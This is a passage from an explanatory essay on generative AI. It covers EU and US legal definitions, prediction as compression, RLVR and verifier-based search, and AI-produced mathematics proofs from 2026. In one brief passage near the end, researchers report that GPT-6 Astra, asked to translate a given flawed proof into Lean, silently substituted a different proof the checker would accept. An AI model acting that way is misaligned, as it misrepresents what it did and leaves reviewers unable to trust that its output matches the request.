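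The law firm Freshfields notes that an earlier draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, which would have covered more models. The Commission raised it after concluding that the smallest models in its original sample were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

### Why language counts as a sign of generality

The Commission singles out language because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It adds that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Models that generate images or video usually have a narrower range of uses, but the Commission includes those that work from text because they can produce many kinds of picture or video.

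This argument is about what language can be used for, and generating new data is not enough by itself. A diffusion model that generates possible weather patterns is generative in the statistical sense, but it gains none of these advantages. The Commission also acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy and says it may consider benchmarks in future.

A model that meets both conditions is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that does not meet them can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission gives several examples of excluded models, most of them trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models built only to play chess or video games, or to simulate weather or other physical systems, do not meet the condition on output. Models that only transcribe speech, read text aloud or compose songs from written prompts meet both conditions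 but are too narrow to qualify.

The Commission also puts image upscaling and the repair of damaged images in this second group. This is a little odd, because an upscaler starts from an image and the criterion refers to generating images from text, but the outcome is the same on either reading.

A general-purpose model above a much higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models.

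The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It can amend or withdraw them as technology changes. The criterion does not appear to have changed in 2026, and at the end of July Mayer Brown still gave the threshold as 10²³. However, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

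### Six test cases

The table applies these definitions to six systems. The game-playing program is a chess engine that learned by playing against itself. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 are Google DeepMind systems that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and AlphaFold 3 also handles other molecules, such as DNA. The yes-or-no model is a large language model that can output only "yes" or "no". The coding agent writes programs, runs them and corrects its mistakes. The entries are interpretations of the definitions' wording, and "unclear" means the wording supports either answer.

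| System | New York | California | China | EU marking duty | EU general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | No | No | No |
| Game-playing program | No | No | No | No | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not | No |
| AlphaFold 3 | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not | No |
| Yes-or-no language model | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if it can do many tasks |
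| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Its underlying model, yes |
| **Effect of a yes** | Little, since the companion law covers other AI too | Disclosure rules for large public systems | Interim measures, if offered to the public | Machine-readable marks on output | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary |

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 show how a definition based on method can separate systems with similar uses. Both take a protein's amino acid sequence and return coordinates for its atoms. AlphaFold 2 computes a structure directly from the sequence, while AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model, so different runs can give different structures. AlphaFold 3 fits New York's wording better because it samples from a distribution learned from known structures. California's wording doesn't distinguish between the two systems, since both produce structures that resemble those in the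 training data, but it is unclear whether a set of coordinates is "synthetic content."

For the EU, the difference in method does not matter. Coordinates are not audio, images or video, and it would be a stretch to call them text just because a file stores them as characters. Neither system generates language, and the closest of the Commission's examples is the model of physical systems, which it excludes.

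The yes-or-no model's output is about as limited as a spam filter's, but it could detect spam, check whether a contract contains a certain clause and judge whether a proof is valid. It could therefore count as general-purpose, even if a regulator decided that two words were not "language" under the criterion. If the restriction is in the product and not in the model, the underlying model can still write freely and keeps its legal status.

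Limiting such a model to yes-or-no answers does not fully prevent it from producing text either. Five answers can distinguish 32 possibilities, enough to identify any of the 26 letters of the alphabet, so a user could extract a 1,000-letter message with 5,000 questions. Whether the system "can generate" content in California's sense may therefore depend on how many questions it allows.

Speech synthesis is the reverse case, with rich output but a narrow range of tasks. A provider of a text-to-speech system generally has to mark the audio as synthetic. But if the model can do nothing else, the general-purpose rules don't require the provider to publish a summary of the model's training content.

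The coding agent is generative under every definition in the table that depends on content, assuming that code counts as text for the marking duty as it does in the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Its developer does not necessarily take on the duties of a model provider. According to the European Commission's online FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

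None of these definitions covers what an agent does with its output, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. The EU's rule for agents that deal with people falls under a separate duty to tell users they are interacting with AI. According to Mayer Brown, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If its provider is unsure whether it will interact with people but thinks this reasonably likely, the agent must disclose this by default.

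## Why does learning to predict text produce problem-solving ability?

Text records the results of much problem solving, including translations, proofs, diagnoses and working programs. A model that predicts such text well has to get many of those results right, so training for prediction also rewards solving problems. Researchers disagree about how far this ability extends. Some doubt that a model trained on human text can become better than the people who wrote it, and others doubt that it learns anything beyond surface patterns in the text.

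### Tasks as text

A task becomes a prediction problem once someone writes it as the start of a text that the answer would naturally continue.

| Task | Prompt | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The French word for "bread" is | pain |
| Classification | "You have won a prize!" Is this email spam? | Yes |
| Arithmetic | 17 + 25 = | 42 |

A language model gives a probability to every text, so it also gives one to every continuation of every prompt:

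p(answer | prompt) = p(prompt followed by answer) / p(prompt)

A single model can therefore translate, filter spam and do arithmetic, though possibly badly. Suppose that after the email in the table, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02. If we compare only these two answers, the model's estimate of the probability that the email is spam is 0.06/0.08, or 75%. The other 0.92 goes to continuations that don't answer the question. Similarly, "17 + 25 =" on a school worksheet usually comes before a blank space and another sum, so a base model that predicts worksheets well will continue with those. People who used early base models had to write prompts that made an answer the most likely continuation.

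Two OpenAI models made this approach famous. According to OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. It could also produce rough summaries without being trained to summarise. When users typed "TL;DR:" after an article, the model continued with a summary, because people on the internet often write one after that abbreviation. GPT-3 (2020), which was about 100 times larger, could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given some worked sums, it correctly answered all the two-digit addition problems in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones.

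This ability is called in-context learning. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, because the examples change only the text that the model conditions on. For example, a prompt might list "2, 2 → 4" and "3, 1 → 4" and end with "5, 3 →". The first example fits both addition and multiplication, while the second fits only addition. If an ideal predictor starts with equal odds on the two rules and allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misprint produced the second answer, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 on addition, so it predicts 8 rather than 15. Pretraining rewards this kind of inference because ordinary documents also have local patterns, such as the layout of a table or the names in a story. It is less clear how closely real transformers follow this ideal.

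### Prediction as compression

The compression argument explains why training might favour a model that can add over one that has only seen many sums. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) sets out the connection between prediction and compression, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. If a model assigns a text probability p, a compressor using the model can store that text in about −log₂ p bits.

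Arithmetic coding can compress the three-token text from the discussion of perplexity, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The actual first token might get the part from 0 to 0.5. Dividing that part in the same way leaves 0 to 0.125 for the second token, and dividing again leaves 0 to 0.0625 for the third. Four binary digits can identify an interval one-sixteenth wide, and anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the text. A worse model that gave the tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 would need 7 bits. Training a model to lower its log-perplexity is therefore the same as training it to compress its data.

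In a file of 1,000 random sums, each adding two two-digit numbers, the answers can range from 20 to 198. A model that assigns equal probability to all 179 possible values needs about 7.5 bits to encode each answer, or about 7,500 bits in total. A model that gives each correct answer a probability of 0.99 needs only about 15 bits for all 1,000. It could do this by memorising the answers to all 8,100 possible questions, but a rule for adding digits and carrying takes up far less space and also works for longer numbers.

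In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that always gives more weight to such compact rules. It averages the predictions of every possible program, giving a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Its code for a text is never longer than the best single program's code plus the length of that program. If a 500-bit program captures the pattern in some data, the predictor uses at most 500 extra bits before it has effectively found the pattern, however long the data are. Nobody can build this predictor, because no computer can carry out the full average. Neural networks also seem somewhat biased towards simple solutions, but there is no comparable guarantee that training will find the rule for addition.

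Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress different kinds of data. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained on web pages, books and code, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
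|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. Either way, a text model beat formats designed for images and sound. It probably did so by learning in context, since compression improved as the model saw more of each 2,048-byte chunk. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the other files.

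These figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so gzip would be much better for anyone who had to send the model along with the file. Gzip can also be used to predict, by treating a byte as probable if it barely lengthens the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to complete photographs. Its completions were much noisier than Chinchilla's, although neither program's were coherent. The argument is therefore only that compressing some texts further, such as the file of sums, requires solving the problems in them, not that every compressor is good at solving problems.

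In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI makes the stronger claim that pretraining creates a model's abilities, while prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw them out. He points to OpenAI's record, in which new abilities kept appearing as base models became better predictors, although nobody could say in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He also expects that as models approach the limit of how predictable text is, smaller improvements in prediction will bring larger gains in ability. One possible reason is that models learn to predict the easy tokens first, so later improvements must come from harder ones. In a worked solution, grammar and common phrases are enough to predict most of the words, but predicting the final number may require doing the calculation.

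OpenAI's record does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because other things also changed between models. Pachocki acknowledges that a chain of thought makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. The comparison of iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 is similarly hard to interpret, because Qwen2.5 outperformed iLLaDA only after post-training, and its reinforcement learning may have either drawn out abilities that both base models already had or added new ones.

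### Can a predictor become better than its sources?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained to predict human writing need not be limited to human ability. His main point is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer could produce the line "8633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. The artificial rules in *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* rely on the same asymmetry.

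More ordinary texts can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists report results after running their experiments, but a model predicting the paper would have to work out those results beforehand. Predicting which spelling mistake someone will make takes detailed knowledge of that person, even though making the mistake takes no special skill. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who correctly guesses each error her error-prone character would make, without being error-prone herself. Writers may also spend days on a passage that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

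*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and some commenters objected to that comparison. One pointed out that brains also predict their sensory input, a task with no upper limit on difficulty, so comparing the two tasks means little without specifying how well each must be done. Yudkowsky answered that he only meant the post to rebut the idea that imitation cannot lead beyond human ability. Another commenter saw no reason to expect networks of realistic size to become such good predictors. This seems right within limits, since the training objective would reward a model for factoring 600-digit numbers, but that doesn't mean any model can learn to do it.

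What a model can predict also differs from what it writes. A perfect predictor of mediocre chess players would play mediocre chess when asked to continue their games. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) investigated when a model can play better than the players it learned from. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess, which offered about a billion games. The models saw only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They received the moves as text, without a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

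The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, while the third did not exceed its limit of 1500. The first two outplayed their sources only at low temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move, as in greedy decoding.

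The mechanism resembles a majority vote. Suppose that in some position three players find the best move 50%, 45% and 40% of the time, and otherwise make various mistakes, none of them common. A model trained on all three learns the average and gives the best move a probability of 0.45. Sampling at a temperature of 1, it plays that move 45% of the time, which is worse than the best player. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model cannot outperform the best player at this temperature when every player is equally likely to have supplied each example, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. At a temperature near 0, however, the model plays the best move every time.

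Voting fails when the players make the same mistake. If all three fall into the same trap 60% of the time, the low-temperature model falls into it every time. This probably explains why the third model didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in the data with the higher rating limit. For the model with the 1000 rating limit, most of the gain came from a few positions. Low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The researchers describe the effect as removing errors and say it isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

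In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can exceed its sources: voting, picking the right expert for each question, and combining what different experts know. To test all three, they created a large set of facts about fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about them.

In the test of voting, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In the test of picking the right expert, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was almost perfect. The second test is closer to how a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and Dostoevsky, since people tend to write about subjects they know.

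Combining knowledge was much harder. If one expert knows where Ana was born and another knows who founded that town, neither can say who founded Ana's birthplace. A model with a billion parameters learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these combined questions correctly, against 20% for a shortcut that guesses from common associations. Accuracy rose steadily with more training on other combined questions. It rose to over 60% when the model could write down the intermediate step, such as the town's name, because each step then needed only one expert's knowledge. Abreu and colleagues did not study whether a model can discover something that follows from none of its sources.

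So the best human author's ability doesn't seem to be a fixed ceiling, but the clearest evidence for exceeding it involves pooling what people already know. Current systems also learn from automatic checks on their own answers, and the ceiling argument does not apply to that training.

### Does prediction involve understanding?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is the best-known statement of the opposing view. It argues that a language model stitches together linguistic forms according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". On this view, readers supply the meaning, and fluent answers are not evidence that the model represents what the words are about.

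Researchers can test this by looking inside a model. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They then trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes got fewer than 2% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity to encode a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board, which showed that the model was using this information. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that even very simple probes worked if they labelled discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

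Researchers have since found similar representations in models that learned chess from text. Zhang and colleagues found that the internal states of their own chess models tended to group by which side was winning. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that prediction training can only teach how symbols combine. They don't settle the question for language, because a board game has a small, exact state that determines which moves are legal, and most text has nothing like it.

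Such representations can also be poor. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions from New York taxi rides. The models almost always gave valid turns, but the street map implied by their directions contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A model can apparently predict well from an internal map that works poorly in unfamiliar conditions.

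In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) tested understanding through behaviour. They proposed that models become better at producing good answers than at recognising them, whereas people usually find recognition easier. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers on 13 language datasets. In one version of each task, participants wrote an answer, and in another they chose between several. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. When GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of a news article, its accuracy was 100% if the other options were obviously wrong and 19% if they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well in both cases.

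GPT-4 also made frequent mistakes when answering questions about its own text. West and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people could answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly. Their image experiments are weaker evidence for the paradox because one system made the pictures and different ones answered questions about them. West and colleagues also cite several studies in which models found errors in their own output.

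*The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Next-token training plausibly explains the gap, because a sentence that begins with the celebrity's name and ends with the parent's trains the model to predict the parent from the celebrity, but not the reverse. Models had little trouble reversing a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the failure seems to come from how training stores facts rather than from an inability to infer the reverse relation.

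The most detailed debate has been about mathematics. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and models may have seen its questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 typically scored lower on the new versions than on the original questions, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. They suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

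In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models and reached a more cautious conclusion. Because versions of the same question are not independent, they adjusted their analysis, and only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make arithmetic harder, and this explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompt formats.

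In a second test, which Długosz and colleagues did not repeat, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The added clauses reduced accuracy for every model, by more than 65% in the worst case. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause generally did not help. These results are better evidence of pattern matching than the results from changing the numbers, since word problems rarely mention a quantity that the solver doesn't need.

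These behavioural results concern models from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's models have since resolved open problems in mathematics, so the broad claim that language models cannot reason mathematically no longer holds. But those models write out long chains of reasoning, which makes it hard to tell how much of their ability comes from prediction alone.

*Think Fast* (2026) measures what models can do without a chain of thought. Progress on a test of causal reasoning was uneven, with normalised scores of 21% for GPT-4o, 37% for GPT-5.4 and 24% for Claude Opus 4.6. The best models could reliably follow a piece of data through five or six linked steps. Strangely, repeating the question 50 times in the prompt, which added no information, raised Opus 4.6's score by about 20 points but lowered the older Opus 4.1's score by more than 8.

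Written reasoning doesn't remove every weakness either. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 problems unlike their training data, each with 32 labelled examples in the prompt. When a problem required 127 steps, both models solved only 3 out of 100, even with a high reasoning setting. With tools for running code, accuracy on the long problems was 88% by a conservative count. The models could evidently write a program for a procedure they could not reliably carry out themselves.

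## When does generating an answer become searching, reasoning or acting?

When a language model answers a question once, it draws one sample from a distribution over possible answers. The systems behind the mathematical proofs, protein designs and robot tests of 2026 add one or more of four things: repeated sampling, a verifier that selects among the samples, further training on what a verifier accepts, and a loop that carries out the model's outputs as actions. Each addition makes the result depend on more than the original distribution, but none of them marks the point where generation ends.

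### Many samples and a verifier

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the 100 answers include a correct one about 87% of the time. Researchers call the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts pass@k, so here pass@1 is 2% and pass@100 is about 87%. Someone who picks one of the 100 answers at random is still right only 2% of the time, so the extra attempts help only if there is some way to recognise a correct answer.

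Choosing the most common answer sometimes works, as it did for the chess models that played better than the players whose games they learned from. It would usually fail here, because about two of the 100 answers are correct, and any mistake that occurs three times would be more common than the correct answer.

A verifier is any procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, such as a test suite or a proof checker. With a perfect one, a user could keep sampling until it accepted an answer, which would take 50 attempts on average. An imperfect verifier does worse than its error rate suggests. If it accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer is correct with probability

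0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.67

If the verifier accepts 5% of the wrong answers, the figure drops to 0.29. The verifier has to be stricter when correct answers are rarer.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in open-source software, where running tests can show whether a fix works. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per problem, it solved 56% at least once, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The problems evidently varied a great deal in difficulty, and the model's chance of solving some of them was close to zero.

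A generator combined with a perfect verifier samples from p(answer | correct). The verifier removes the incorrect answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. The generator could have produced any answer the search finds on its own, although the probability might have been very low.

### Training on the verifier's decisions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses the verifier during training. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. DeepSeekMath also introduced a popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works roughly as follows:

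1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, each with its chain of thought.
2. The verifier gives each answer a score of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and usually rescales the result.
4. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable.

If two answers out of eight are correct, the average score is 0.25, so before rescaling the correct answers get 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a 2% success rate, all eight are wrong in about 85% of groups.

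In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token of text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the target from likely text to rewarded text. The model writes the text, and its score depends on whether the answer passes a check. A blank space may be likely after "17 + 25 =", but only "42" earns the reward. A strange derivation that no textbook would print earns as much as an elegant one if both reach the right answer.

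Many versions of RLVR also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original one. If the model could choose its distribution over answers freely for each problem, the best choice would be

p_new(answer) ∝ p_original(answer) × exp(reward / β)

With β = 0.2, a correct answer's weight grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and the success rate rises from 2% to 75%. As β approaches zero, the result approaches p(answer | correct), the same distribution that sampling with a perfect verifier produces. Ideally, then, the trained model can find in one attempt a correct answer that previously took a search of 50 attempts on average, and it no longer needs the verifier.

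Some of the search also happens within a single sample. A model rewarded only for its final answer can use its chain of thought to try one approach, find a mistake and start again. Software outside the model receives one sample, but that sample may contain several attempts and the model's checks on them. This is much of what developers mean when they call a model a reasoning model.

### Does this training add ability?

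In the formula above, an answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero. This suggests that RLVR can only sharpen what the base model could already do, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found evidence for this. On several mathematics benchmarks, RLVR-trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts per problem, but the base models consistently overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts.

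An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross:

| | Solves A, per attempt | Solves B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as likely to answer correctly on a single attempt. But it no longer finds a solution that the base model would usually find at least once in 100 attempts.

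*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that, at large k, pass@k credits a model for correct answers reached by bad reasoning. If a contest's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses at a problem have about a 63% chance of including the right answer. When the researchers also required the chain of thought to be correct, the trained models kept their advantage over the base models at every k. This weakens the case against RLVR in mathematics, but it matters less for programming, since a lucky guess seldom passes a good set of tests.

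Nvidia researchers replied differently in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that earlier experiments had trained models too briefly and on too few kinds of task. They trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of problems including logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference point for the KL penalty. The trained model beat its starting model across a wide range of k and solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. It improved most on tasks where the starting model was weak.

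*The Invisible Leash* (2025) is closer to Yue and colleagues' view. It concludes that current RLVR mainly preserves the set of problems a base model can solve, and considers the method unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in an arbitrary model such as GPT-2. Work from 2026 is still divided. The updated version of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence from Morris and colleagues (2026) that RLVR may activate latent abilities more than it adds knowledge. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RLVR gets no signal from problems on which every sample fails, the ones that most require new reasoning. But it argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can supply the missing structure and extend what the model can solve.

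The curriculum argument points to a gap in the sharpening view. The formula treats each problem separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on a harder one from practically zero to 1%, after which the verifier starts to accept some answers and the model can learn from them. The sharpening view also depends on what "could already do" means. Language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability, so in a formal sense the base model could already produce any proof. By that standard, raising a solution's probability from one in a trillion to one in two counts as sharpening, but for anyone using the model it is a new ability. The pass@k experiments best fit the modest view that short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly sharpens, while longer or better-ordered training can do more.

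### A loop with tools

An agent's outputs have effects, and the results return to the model as new input. If o₁ is what the agent first observes and a₁ is its first action, the probability of a whole run is

p(o₁) × π(a₁ | o₁) × p(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) × …

The model supplies only the factors marked π. The environment, which might be a computer, a website or a room, supplies the others. A language model without tools can write "all tests passed" after a program because that line is likely to follow. When an agent runs the tests, the result it gets depends on the program.

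Feedback can make search far more efficient than filtering. Suppose someone must find a secret whole number from 1 to 1,000. If a verifier only accepts or rejects each guess, independent random guessing takes 1,000 attempts on average. If the verifier also replies "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess, someone who always guesses the middle of the remaining range needs at most ten. Error messages and failed tests are rarely this precise, but they let an agent improve its last attempt instead of starting again, as repeated sampling does.

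The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a system can learn to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments by acting in them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own connecting software and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. Each score therefore reflects the combined performance of the model and the software around it.

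### Proofs of open problems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop infinite speed in a finite time, and the question became one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, for a fluid under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail to separate some of the contributions.

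The generator was an internal OpenAI model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It was still in training, and OpenAI switched to a newer version during the effort. Its copies worked as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within groups. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down.

Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about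 130 billion tokens, an average of roughly 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents. The agents built on each other's partial results, so their attempts were not independent samples.

People also contributed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to Scientific American, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed the method of using the outside force to break the equations, and Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's models, used it to prove a breakdown for the Euler equations in August. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that it later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified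 data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

The checker was Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean therefore seems to have confirmed the result rather than guided the search, although the agents could run code and some may have used a checker while searching.

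Lean also checks only the Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the code with OpenAI's written paper and found that the arguments differ in places. For example, to bound the derivatives of one function up to a given order, the paper uses four additional derivatives of another function, while the code uses five. Bastounis et al. accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but the written proof still needs ordinary review.

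Bastounis and colleagues showed how such differences arise on a smaller problem. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors. It had searched for a proof the checker would accept instead of translating the one it was given. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI has responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

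OpenAI's release of October 6 relied much less on search from outside the model. It contained 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given to an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt. They took an average of about three hours of computation each, at the level of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the prompt included an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

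*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that three hours is very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. This rules out a team of 10,000 agents for each result but leaves room for a great deal of trial and error inside one chain of thought. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of those it posed, and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, the kind of answer a simple generate-and-test search might find.

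Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the best-known result in the collection did need more than the standard procedure. The model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread, has a real part above 7/8. Earlier methods had ruled out zeros only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows.

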